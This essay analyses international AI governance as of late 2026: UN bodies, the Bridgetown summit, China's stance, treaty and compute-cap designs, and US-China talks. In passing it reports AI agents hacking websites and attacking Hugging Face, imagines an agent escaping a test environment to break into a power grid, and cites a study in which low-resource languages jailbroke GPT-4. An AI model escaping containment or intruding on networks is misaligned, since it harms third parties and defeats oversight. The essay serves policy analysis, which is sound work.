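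The next Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, is more ambitious. Its co-chairs must hold consultations among governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities for international governance. Even these would be shared political positions with no binding force.

### Altman and Amodei at the Security Council

AI dominated the General Assembly's opening week in September 2026. Gill counted 135 leaders who raised concerns about it in their speeches, up from three in 2017. Finland and Norway led a declaration that AI must stay under human control. Twenty-two countries adopted it at first, and by late November 32 countries and the European Commission had signed it.

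On 23 September the Security Council heard from Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agents had attacked. Altman told the Council that "the most important decisions cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone". Amodei warned that badly managed AI could be a risk to humanity as a whole. He singled out the dangers of terrorists using AI to make biological weapons and developers losing control of their own models.

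Amodei also made the most specific requests. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) lists them as agreements against using AI to develop biological weapons, common standards for testing models, better ways to evaluate and verify, and international reporting of serious incidents. According to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*, he promised that Anthropic would "slow down as much as necessary" to make each new system safe, but said the problem was bigger than one company. Bengio told the Council not to accept the companies' claim that they were trapped in a race.

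The states took familiar positions. Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said that governments could not rely on technology companies to protect the public, and promised to put AI at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. France's foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, who chaired the meeting, wanted an international framework to regulate AI. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, asked for stronger regulation, emergency response mechanisms and cooperation across borders. The United States opposed a global regulator, and its representative, Michael Kratsios, wanted international cooperation to focus on sharing good practice.

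The briefing imposed no duties, but it put on record that the heads of two leading American developers wanted more international rules than their own government did. That weakens the common objection that outsiders want to impose global standards on the industry. But a company loses nothing by asking for rules, and it can do so knowing they are unlikely to be adopted.

Tony Oweke, a former adviser to Kenya's UN mission who helped create the Panel and the Dialogue, had made a similar complaint two days earlier. He told Stokel-Walker that technology companies kept calling on governments to act together and then "failed to show up in any meaningful ways" when the UN discussed AI. A better test of the companies' sincerity would be whether they give outside evaluators access to their models and report their accidents without waiting for a treaty.

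### The Bridgetown summit

Guterres made his most ambitious proposal on AI on 23 November 2026, five weeks before he was due to leave office. At the close of a special summit on AI safety held by the UN and Barbados in Bridgetown, he called on member states to draw up within a year a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with independent and credible oversight. Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*, citing Agence France-Presse, quotes him making this request. According to the UN's English account, he asked states only to "begin discussions" on a framework, which is a much easier request to satisfy.

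The framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, and independent evaluation of advanced models. States would also tell each other about serious incidents and near misses, and help poorer countries put these measures into practice. WAM (2026), the Emirati news agency, reports that Guterres used his opening speech to ask for comparable assessments and common terminology, so that different national systems could work together. He did not want one set of rules for everybody. If Britain and Ghana define a dangerous capability in the same way, for instance, Ghana can rely on a British test instead of repeating it.

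Gill said of the proposal, "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation," but something that countries could use to build their own safety systems. Most of the contents suit that approach, because a government can adopt a shared vocabulary without anyone's permission. Independent evaluation of frontier models, the most important item, is the one that most needs American and Chinese consent, because only the developer or a government with authority over the developer can give an evaluator access to the model.

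The organisers had not planned a negotiated text, and the summit ended with the hosts issuing a statement called the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity. Berliner Zeitung described it as a political appeal without firm financial commitments and found no evidence that the United States or China had promised to join the framework. The United States had planned to send a senior diplomat, and the UN expected Chinese experts to attend.

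Military AI was not on the summit's agenda, though Guterres repeated his demand for a ban on autonomous weapons. Shortly before the summit, states negotiating on those weapons in Geneva had agreed only to extend their talks until 2028.

### What poorer countries want

Many governments in Bridgetown saw control of superintelligence as only part of the subject. They also wanted the means to test AI and enough computing power to use it.

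Testing matters because a model that is safe in English may not be safe in another language. Developers do most of their safety training in widely spoken languages, and the training carries over unevenly. *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (Yong, Menghini and Bach, 2023) found that for 79% of harmful requests, GPT-4 complied with at least one translation into a language such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic, compared with fewer than 1% of requests in English. That model is now old, but in a brief published the day before the summit, the Scientific Panel still urged countries to test systems in their own languages to find out where they fail or are unsafe. Vukosi Marivate, a Panel member from the University of Pretoria, said that models perform clearly worse in African languages and Caribbean creoles, although more than 1,000 languages have the foundations to catch up.

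One of the best arguments for broad participation is that it lets poorer countries contribute to safety. A South African university can find many more Zulu speakers than a laboratory in San Francisco is likely to employ. What those speakers discover will also protect users elsewhere, because an attacker in any country can use a translation program to write in Zulu.

Computing power is harder to provide. Guterres proposed a Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building with about $3 billion in initial pledges, but the Bridgetown statement named no donors. Split equally among the 111 countries he described as new to AI discussions, $3 billion would give each about $27 million, enough for some advanced chips but far too little for a frontier data centre. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that participants therefore suggested that countries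 share regional pools of chips. The pools are still a proposal, while the training network already has 27 centres in five regions.

Mottley wanted every country to be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. She also called for investment in local infrastructure, more varied datasets and training for workers, according to TechCentral.ie's *UN chief Guterres calls for global framework to manage risks*. Her kill switch, which she thought should be a condition of sale, would serve the same aim by letting a small state stop using a foreign product on its own authority. One small market has little bargaining power over a frontier developer, but fifty countries with the same condition in their contracts would have a good deal more, and the UN is an obvious place for them to agree on the wording.

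These demands complicate the campaign to slow AI down. A government that lacks doctors or teachers may reasonably want more AI soon. Brad Smith of Microsoft appealed to that wish when he told the summit that AI was in some ways moving faster than safety, but that its spread needed to speed up, especially in the global South. Wanting wider access to AI is compatible with wanting to slow its development, since a country can adopt today's models widely while asking others not to train much more powerful ones. Still, an Assembly in which poorer countries hold most of the votes might not vote for a moratorium.

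### China's position

China is the most powerful supporter of a UN-centred system. President Xi Jinping launched a Global AI Governance Initiative in 2023, which backed an international AI institution within the UN framework. In 2024 China sponsored a General Assembly resolution on helping poorer countries build AI capacity, a few months after the United States sponsored the Assembly's first resolution on AI. Both resolutions passed by consensus.

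Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues (2025) set out the reasoning at length in *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, written for the World Internet Conference. The contributors include many Chinese companies and state institutions, though the paper is not an official statement and one of its two leaders works at Cambridge. They argue that AI's risks cross borders, that no country can contain them alone, and that competing regional schemes have fragmented governance. They also object to export controls and "technological blockades", which they say make countries less willing to cooperate. This objection is plainly aimed at the United States, whose restrictions on advanced chips hurt Chinese developers.

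In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, and his government suggested Shanghai for its headquarters. Chinese officials say it would complement the UN by sharing technology and coordinating rules and standards. But it could also divide global AI governance, which China says it wants to unite. A body based in Shanghai, with China as its founder and probably its main funder, would give Beijing influence that it lacks in the UN General Assembly, where it has one of 193 equal votes.

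China supports global rules but not slowing down. Its 2023 initiative gives development and security equal weight and opposes using controls to hold back other countries' AI. A month after Li's proposal, his government set a target of more than 70% adoption of AI agents and devices in China by 2027. To Beijing, a call to slow down can look like an attempt by the leading country to keep its lead, particularly when the call comes from American companies whose government restricts China's access to chips. China accepts safety testing, labelling of AI-generated material and emergency plans, but treats them as ways to make rapid development safe.

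China's position is coherent, but so far it has required little of China. The UN bodies it supports cannot inspect Chinese laboratories or military AI. The American resolution in 2024 gave the UN no such power over American laboratories or military AI either. A proposal to let foreign inspectors check Chinese and American data centres on equal terms would be a real test of both countries' positions.

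### Assessing and convening without the power to compel

The obvious objection is that the people who could stop a dangerous model are free to ignore both the UN's panel, which writes reports, and its forum, which holds meetings. Campaigners for tougher rules agree. Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, welcomed the September speeches on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, an American advocacy group, but wanted every country to pass licensing and liability laws and halt work on the most dangerous capabilities.

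The UN's defenders mostly accept that it cannot compel anyone. Nighat Dad, a Pakistani digital-rights lawyer who has advised the UN on AI, told Stokel-Walker that "the brakes sit with a handful of AI companies" and the governments that host them. She thinks the UN's job is to protect everyone else's interests.

Friederike Schüür of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, thinks the UN should leave alone whatever national or regional governments can do for themselves and concentrate on problems that cross borders. Her example is monitoring AI incidents. If an AI agent attacks a bank in one country and a power company in another, both governments may miss the pattern, but a shared reporting system might reveal it. Countries could build such a system without agreeing on a moratorium or on who should lead in AI.

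Doreen Bogdan-Martin, who heads the UN's International Telecommunication Union, puts more weight on technical standards, which turn vague promises about safety into requirements that engineers can meet. Standards can become binding without the UN's help when governments write them into law or buyers include them in contracts. Similarly, President Macron argued in Bridgetown that companies should have to accept the principles of France's Paris Call for AI Security before they can sell in a market.

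These are good answers for incident reporting, testing and standards, where states gain from cooperating and none has to give up a lead. They are much weaker for halting frontier development. If the American government decided that a dangerous training run was vital to national security, the UN could publish the evidence and give other states a place to object, but the run would go ahead. Oweke, who worked to create these bodies, told Stokel-Walker that any role beyond frank discussion would require persuading Washington and its allies to invest in the UN, which he called "an extremely uphill task".

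The General Assembly can change the mandates of the Panel and the Dialogue, and may decide whether to continue them when it reviews the Global Digital Compact during its 82nd session, which opens in September 2027. Oweke sees the review as a chance to give them "more teeth", perhaps by letting them work on norms, though the Assembly could just as well weaken them or let them lapse. States needn't wait for the review, because any member can propose a resolution at any time. If states met Guterres's deadline of November 2027, the framework would be ready early in the session, in time for the review.

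Guterres will not be in office to press for it. He said he would advise his successor to pay particular attention to the control of AI, but nobody knows who the successor will be. *UN still hasn't agreed on next secretary-general as Dec 31 deadline nears*, an Associated Press report from early December 2026 carried by Business Standard, describes ten secret polls in the Security Council without a result. Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica led the tenth with 11 votes in favour and four against, but two of the votes against came from permanent members, either of which could veto her. Some diplomats speculate that a UN under-secretary-general could act as caretaker if the Council has not chosen anyone by 31 December.

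## The case for a treaty and an agency with power to inspect and forbid

The framework Guterres proposed in Bridgetown would let each developer and its government decide whether to train a dangerous model. Supporters of a stronger treaty want other countries to be able to stop such training.

Supporters of a treaty argue that even a well-meaning company has too little reason to be careful. A company that delays a model for six months of safety work bears the whole cost of the delay. If it skips the work and loses control of a powerful system, most of the harm could fall on people who never bought the product. Pledges don't fix this, because a company can abandon a pledge once keeping it becomes expensive, and advice from a UN panel is even easier to ignore.

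One careless developer can also greatly increase the risk to everyone, even when the others are careful. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that ten developers each have a 1% chance per year of causing a global catastrophe. The chance that at least one does is then about 9.6% a year. If all ten take precautions that cut their own risk to 0.1%, the total falls to about 1%. If one refuses, the total is about 1.9%, nearly twice as high. Voluntary rules tend to attract companies that were already careful.

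Supporters add that an authority has to act before a model exists. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, argue that a system could improve rapidly during training, so an audit of the finished product might come too late. Persuasion's June 2026 essay *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* criticizes the American government's voluntary reviews and export controls for treating AI as a weapon in human hands, when a superintelligence could pursue its own objectives.

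A national ban wouldn't last. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, and that if both countries stopped, the next developer might need a couple of years.

The case for a treaty and an agency depends on the premise that one developer's failure could harm everyone. If the worst likely accident is a hacked bank, ordinary law and insurance can deal with it.

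### What each design would forbid

People who accept the argument still disagree about what to forbid. The mildest proposals let frontier development continue under supervision. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an agency modelled on the IAEA, while *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes certifying whole countries and restricting trade with uncertified ones. Hausenloy and colleagues would confine the most dangerous work to one international laboratory. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a tentative research note, describes a joint project under much stronger American control. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would halt frontier development altogether.

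| Design | What it forbids | Who decides | Who inspects | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA-style agency (Belfield) | Frontier training without national oversight, from about 10²⁶ FLOP | National regulators | National regulators, with the agency checking them | Loss of advanced chips |
| Certification (Trager and colleagues) | Whatever falls below agreed minimum standards | Participating states | Each state at home, with an international body assessing the state | Bans on AI-related imports and chip exports |
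| Exclusive laboratory (Hausenloy and colleagues) | Training elsewhere above 10²⁴ FLOP | Member states | Cloud companies and governments, with members checking each other | Export controls on chips |
| Joint project (Forethought) | Training above 10²⁷ FLOP without permission | Members, with 52% of votes for the United States | The project | Exclusion from AI-related trade |
| Halt (Scher and colleagues) | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP, and some research | The United States and China, each with a veto | Inspectors from both, and a technical body | Loss of chips, sanctions, disruption of the project |

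The FLOP figures range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷, so two governments could both sign "a limit on dangerous training" and mean limits that differ by a factor of a thousand.

### Inspectors and a bargain over chips

The idea of an "IAEA for AI" became popular in 2023. An opinion article in TIME that year reported that President Biden and the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had discussed such an institution, and that Guterres wanted one too. His own advisers later declined to recommend one at that stage.

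Belfield proposes that governments first regulate their own developers. The agency would then check that each government's regulator was doing its job, and might in time inspect data centres itself. Like the IAEA, it would spread the benefits of the technology and guard against its misuse. He expects the whole structure to take years or decades to build.

The reward for cooperation comes from a second agreement, modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Under the NPT, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise that the nuclear powers would pursue disarmament. In Belfield's version, only countries with certified regulation may import advanced AI chips. He thinks this could be easier to enforce than nuclear controls, because many steps in making AI chips are carried out by only one to three companies,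 while controlled nuclear goods each have between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide.

This bargain is risky because the computing power it offers as a reward is also the main thing a country needs to build dangerous AI. A chip used to read X-rays in a Nairobi hospital could also help train a forbidden model. Belfield would therefore give every advanced chip an identity number, record each change of owner, audit chips at random and eventually build safeguards into the hardware. The risk also depends on quantity. A hospital needs a handful of chips and a frontier training run needs tens of thousands, so a country could receive a lot of useful computing power before it became a threat.

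Fairness is a harder problem. The NPT let five countries keep nuclear weapons while the other members agreed not to acquire them. Belfield's plan could create a similar inequality, because it includes a frontier project led by the United States and its allies and leaves agreements with adversaries until the last phase. China already objects to American chip controls and is unlikely to welcome a treaty that makes them permanent for countries outside the system.

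### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager and colleagues based their design partly on the Financial Action Task Force, which assesses countries' defences against money laundering and publicly names those that fall short, making banks elsewhere wary of dealing with them. An International AI Organization would assess countries' oversight of AI in the same way.

Trager, Kreps and Harack explain in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* that a few major states could start the regime without waiting for the rest. To earn a certificate, a state would have to ban imports of goods that integrate AI from uncertified countries. It might also have to stop selling those countries specialised chips. Each new member would increase the trade that the others lose by staying out. Governments would also avoid the embarrassment of admitting foreign inspectors to their companies'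 data centres, because the international organisation would assess their regulators.

The penalty may be too strong to use against the countries that matter most. Companies now use AI to design products, write software and answer customers, so a ban on goods that integrate AI could cover much of what a rich country exports. Germany, for example, would probably not refuse American software even if the United States lost its certificate. The threat would work better against a small country trying to attract developers with lax rules. That would be useful, but most frontier AI is developed elsewhere.

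The plan also leaves out systems that states build for military or intelligence purposes, which Trager and colleagues think need different rules. A government could therefore keep its certificate while its defence ministry trained a model that the standards forbid companies to train.

### One laboratory with exclusive rights

A joint laboratory would address the race between developers by leaving only one. In the plan by Hausenloy and colleagues, governments would order cloud companies to block any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP outside the laboratory. Inside, researchers would start with models about as capable as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, and try to make them provably safe before building anything stronger. If they failed, they would stop and wait for a breakthrough. The laboratory's computers would have no connection to the internet, and a scientist who leaked its secrets could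 go to prison.

Hausenloy and colleagues admit that one central laboratory might produce fewer good ideas than many competing ones, and suggest a network of fewer than ten laboratories as an alternative. They propose a neutral location such as Singapore but say little about how the members would vote, even though whoever wins those votes might control the most powerful technology in the world.

Forethought gives a much fuller answer. Its project takes its name and structure from Intelsat, the satellite organisation that the United States and its partners set up in 1964. The United States would hold 52% of the votes, and eight other founding countries would share 15%. All countries that obeyed the rules would divide 10%, and the remaining 23% would be for sale, although companies that bought shares could not vote. The United States could settle ordinary questions alone, and nobody could outvote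 it. Major questions, such as what values to give the AI or when to release it, would need two-thirds of the votes and six of the nine founders, so any four founders could block a decision.

A government that held half of the data centres might seize them. To prevent this, leaders of every founding country would have a kill switch for the project's data centres. The project would also encrypt its models and divide the pieces among the founders, so that six of the nine would have to agree before anyone could unlock a model. These measures would make a takeover slower and more visible, but I wouldn't call them reliable. American soldiers could disconnect a foreign switch, and a model has to be decrypted, at least inside the chip, before it can run.

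Forethought thinks the United States has to have this much power because it wouldn't join otherwise. China could join but would not be a founder, and Forethought accepts that leaving it out could lead to racing or conflict. The project might also speed AI up, since it would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than companies would attempt. Forethought would accept earlier AGI in exchange for a lead big enough to let the project slow down at the dangerous moments. This is very different from the plan by Hausenloy and colleagues, which matters to anyone who wants a laboratory because it would be cautious.

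Both plans try to share the benefits of AI without releasing the models. Hausenloy and colleagues would share discoveries, such as a cancer drug, which cost little to pass on and, unlike a model, cannot be used to hack a bank. They concede that some safety research is dangerous to share. For example, a method that gets the same ability out of a smaller model could make the largest models much more powerful. The laboratory would therefore have to vet what it published.

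Forethought proposes that the project sell other countries restricted access to its models and pay them part of the profits. If the project made $1 trillion in a year and all 193 UN members qualified, Barbados would receive about $260 million. That is a lot for a small country, but the arrangement would make Barbados a customer and minor shareholder, whereas Mottley wants her country to build AI on its own terms.

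### An outright halt

The doctors' moratorium gave no test for which projects had to stop. The MIRI draft gives exact numbers, which Scher and colleagues call their best guesses:

- Training a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP is illegal.
- Training with between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP needs approval and monitoring.
- Training with less than 10²² FLOP needs no permission.
- Further training of an existing model is illegal above 10²³ FLOP.
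- Any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a declared facility that inspectors can enter.

The chip limit helps enforce the training limits. Someone with an undeclared cluster of sixteen H100s running at half capacity could do minor work quickly, reaching 10²² FLOP in about a week, but would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ and break the main rule.

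*Taking control* (2023) had already recommended banning models above this upper limit of 10²⁴ FLOP and regulating those in a band below it, and *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) turned the idea into a draft treaty. The limit is severe, because DeepSeek-V3 used about three times as much compute and between 50 and 100 models had passed the limit by mid-2025. People could keep using those models, and developers could still build specialised systems for medicine or self-driving cars, but general-purpose AI would stop advancing.

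The draft also restricts research, to keep AI from advancing by other routes. Scientists could not work on better training methods for general-purpose models, ways to spread training across hidden sites, or more efficient AI chips. Scher and colleagues dislike this part of the plan but include it because better methods steadily reduce the computing power needed to build a dangerous model, and ordinary computers would eventually be enough to build one.

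Ending the halt may be harder than starting it. Scher and colleagues suggest waiting until researchers have spent years successfully solving problems of alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) and agree that their methods would work on a superintelligence. Governments would also need strong controls on misuse and a globally monitored project to build it. Meeting these conditions could take decades. World leaders might add others, such as a solution to unemployment, and a halt meant to prevent extinction could then last as long as any government blamed AI for a social problem.

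Scher and colleagues reply that nobody knows how hard alignment is, so it is wiser to prepare for a long halt and shorten it later. That is reasonable if the halt holds. But they acknowledge that leaders may one day fear a secret project more than an open race and abandon the agreement, whether or not anyone has solved alignment.

### One training run under two designs

Suppose a company in London plans to train a model with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which would take about 60,000 H100s a hundred days.

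In the mature form of Belfield's system, the company first notifies the British regulator and submits a safety case, a structured argument that the training run is acceptably safe. The company describes the abilities it expects, its testing plans and its protections against theft. Independent assessors review the case, and the regulator approves or refuses the run. While training continues, auditors check reports of how the data centre uses its chips. They may also send coded challenges to random chips, since a chip secretly doing other work may fail to answer in time. Before release, outside testers examine the model, and the regulator can demand more tests or safeguards.

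If the company trains a model in secret, Britain can stop the training and punish both the company and the data centre. If Britain knowingly ignores this, the international agency can find that Britain has broken the rules, and Britain loses its right to import advanced chips. Losing that right would harm Britain, but it would still have the chips it had already bought, and perhaps the finished model.

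Under the MIRI draft, the company can't begin its training run because the run is 200 times the legal limit, and nobody examines its safety case. Scher and colleagues would prefer to judge models by what they can do, but they think nobody can confidently predict that before training.

The company might then plan a run of 5 × 10²³ FLOP, which it would not have to report to Belfield's regulator. Under the MIRI draft, it must report the run in advance and open all its code and data to the agreement's technical body. American and Chinese inspectors visit the data centre to check that the company is using only approved methods, and training can start only if both sides sign. The technical body can ask for copies of the model as it develops and pause the run if the model's abilities look worrying.

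If another country suspects that the company is secretly training the larger model, Britain has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain. The Executive Council, initially the United States and China, can order an inspection, and Britain must then admit inspectors within 24 hours. If they find a violation, the Council can call for sanctions, make Britain give up chips, or recommend that other countries act to stop the project. Scher and colleagues write that states could escalate to "other means at their disposal", a phrase broad enough to include sabotage or an air strike.

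The procedure is quick and severe when the suspect is in London, but it works much less well when the suspect is in California or Shanghai. The Council acts only by consensus, so the United States and China could each veto inspections of their own sites. The draft therefore has the same weakness as the Security Council in the two countries where it matters most. To compensate, it has each superpower gather intelligence on the other and it protects whistleblowers, so a violator might still fear exposure. But as a last resort, the two countries would still have to rely on threatening each other, as they do now.

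### Whether the agency could abuse its power

Everyone outside the two superpowers has reason to worry about this arrangement. A French company would have to show its training code to inspectors from the United States and China, where its main competitors are based. The inspectors would not be allowed to take data away, but they could remember what they read. Barbados, which has little say over frontier AI today, would have no vote on the Council that governed it. Scher and colleagues say that the Council could add members, and that a small Council can act faster.

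Researchers have more to fear from their own governments. The draft requires each country to set up an agency that keeps track of people working near the forbidden subjects and punishes those who break the rules. Foreign officials could interview them and monitor where they work. Scher and colleagues suggest that states might explore treating the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity. An authoritarian government could easily use such powers against a computer scientist it disliked for other reasons.

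They reply that the alternative is worse, because if a company builds a superintelligence that obeys its owners, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. They also point out that governments already inspect nuclear plants and restrict nuclear research. They propose narrow legal powers and greater transparency. The head of the technical body could tighten the limits alone in an emergency, but only for thirty days unless the Council agreed.

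This is a strong reply to someone who expects superintelligence soon, but a much weaker one to someone who thinks it is distant or impossible, because for that person the agency's powers are the nearer danger. The safeguards also mostly protect the two superpowers from the agency, and do less to protect Chinese or American researchers from their own governments.

### Who supports a treaty

In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates and former heads of state, signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines. Maria Ressa, who now co-chairs the Scientific Panel, announced it at the UN. The signatories asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do or be used for, and to enforce the agreement. They left the list to governments, although the organisers' examples included AI control of nuclear weapons and systems that copy themselves without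 permission. A few weeks before the deadline, governments are not close to such an agreement.

The statement on superintelligence that followed in October 2025 was narrower and tougher. Its signatories called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can do it safely, along with "strong public buy-in". Tens of thousands of people signed. Miotti points out in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that they included Steve Bannon, once an adviser to President Trump, and Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser. Such different people could agree because the statement was so short. Their signatures don't mean that either would accept a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, or Chinese inspectors in a Californian data centre.

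Andrea Miotti, who helped write the plan for an exclusive laboratory in 2023, now runs the campaign group ControlAI. In September 2026, the heads of several AI companies endorsed "pacing" development. Miotti rejects this as inadequate because he thinks a slower path to superintelligence would lead to the same outcome. His group drafted the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced in the British Parliament the same month. The bill would ban superintelligence in Britain and commit the government to seeking an international ban.

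The bill defines superintelligence as AI that can seriously damage national security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert" or otherwise defeat the authorities, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). A regulator can't test a system against that definition before it is built, so the bill would depend heavily on its other main power, to monitor and restrict the "precursors" of superintelligence. The MIRI draft avoids the problem by presuming that anyone who breaks its limits without permission is trying to build a superintelligence.

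More than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill, but the government said it was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Parliament scheduled a second reading for 13 November 2026. Such bills rarely become law without government backing, and Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* predicted that this one would not get much further.

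In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed an Artificial Superintelligence Ban Act, which would also pause AI development more generally until the country has safety regulations (Perrigo, 2026, *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*). Like Sobel's bill, it aims for an international agreement.

No government that hosts a leading developer has endorsed a treaty this strong. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will does not exist, and propose reaching their agreement in stages, starting with transparency and measures to build confidence between states. Governments could take those first steps without deciding whether they would accept the full agreement.

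## The case for agreement among the few states and companies that build frontier AI

A treaty as strong as the MIRI draft would need the consent of the US and Chinese governments, and neither has given it. Others want to start with the same two governments and a few companies, but ask much less of them.

Supporters of such an agreement base their argument on how few organisations build frontier AI. Most are American or Chinese, so if both governments and perhaps ten companies adopted a precaution, it would cover nearly all frontier training, whatever the other 191 UN members did.

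A small group can also move faster, because each extra party brings domestic disputes and reasons to weaken the text. Speed matters because open-weight models follow the frontier so closely that five years of talks would produce rules for models anyone could already download. Two governments can also share details that neither would tell all 193 UN member states, such as exactly how an AI agent got into a bank's systems.

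An agreement among a few states can still lead to universal rules later. In July 1963 American, British and Soviet negotiators in Moscow finished the treaty against nuclear tests above ground in less than two weeks, after years of argument about testing. More than a hundred other states have since joined. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, seems to have a similar sequence in mind for AI. He said in October 2026 that China and the United States should "jointly discuss globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026).

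### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice premier, led a first round of talks on AI in September 2026, according to the Taiwanese outlet UDN in *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. China's commerce ministry confirmed in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) that the talks were part of the two countries' regular trade negotiations. American and Chinese officials had already met about AI in Geneva in May 2024, so this was the first AI dialogue only within the trade negotiations.

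Presidents Trump and Xi approved the results in Washington a few days later, and each government published its own text. The key passage of the White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), is quoted in the Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). It announces a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) has nearly the same words and adds that the two armed forces will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible".

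The texts differ on what to call the technology. The White House says the leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", but the Chinese text says "AI" throughout. China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. The difference is harmless in a fact sheet, but in a binding agreement, a lawyer could argue that a rule about "super intelligence" doesn't apply to ordinary models.

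In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices" for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said that neither country should have illusions about their differences. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) notes that he didn't say whether the incident channel was working yet. Trump had been less enthusiastic in September, when he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

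Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. In the Chinese state news agency's account, carried in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi asked for closer coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. The account doesn't describe any new agreement on weapons.

The claim about weapons comes from Bessent. He told CNBC the next day that the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne. In the same interview he said, more narrowly, that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". The wider version would rule out most lethal autonomous weapons, while the narrower one might allow all of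 them. For example, a drone that picks out and kills one soldier has made a military decision, but few generals would call that a major action.

Until both governments publish the same wording, it is safer to treat this as one official's description of a conversation. Even the narrower promise would go further than the last such promise, in November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

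The next round of the AI dialogue was due on 27 November, according to UDN, but it has not been confirmed that the delegations met. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. AsiaOne lists tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce, which expires on 10 January 2027, as the business for that meeting. AI may well come up, but nobody has announced an AI agreement for them to sign.

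Holding the AI dialogue within the trade talks puts AI on the agenda of powerful officials who meet often, but a collapse of the trade truce could also end the AI talks. New American limits on China's access to chips, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, had already led China to threaten countermeasures.

### How an incident channel would work

Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks online by itself, and the agent escapes its test environment and breaks into a Chinese power company's network. Something similar has already happened to a third country. According to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had hacked into websites including an Australian government data portal.

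The power company's engineers see commands arriving from rented servers in Virginia. The commands could look much the same whether an American spy, a criminal or a runaway program sent them. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, thinks it is unclear how either government would convince the other that "a deliberate attack was not underway".

If the channel works, a Chinese official contacts a named American counterpart and passes on the times of the intrusion and the addresses it came from. The American official finds out which company rents the servers and gets it to stop the agent. The company hands over the agent's logs, and the American side forwards enough of them for the Chinese engineers to find stolen passwords and any copies the agent left behind. China holds off retaliating in the meantime. If the American company notices the escape first, the American side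 warns the Chinese side, and the warning will be much more convincing because attackers rarely alert their targets.

The channel can't prove that the intrusion was an accident. If the intrusion stops ten minutes after the American official promises it will, China learns that somebody in America could control the agent, which would also be true of a deliberate attack. A government caught spying could even use the channel to blame a runaway agent. Logs help, but the side that sends them can edit them. Both governments would therefore have to check each report against what their own technicians and spies could see, and a record of honest reports about small accidents would make a report about a large one easier to believe.

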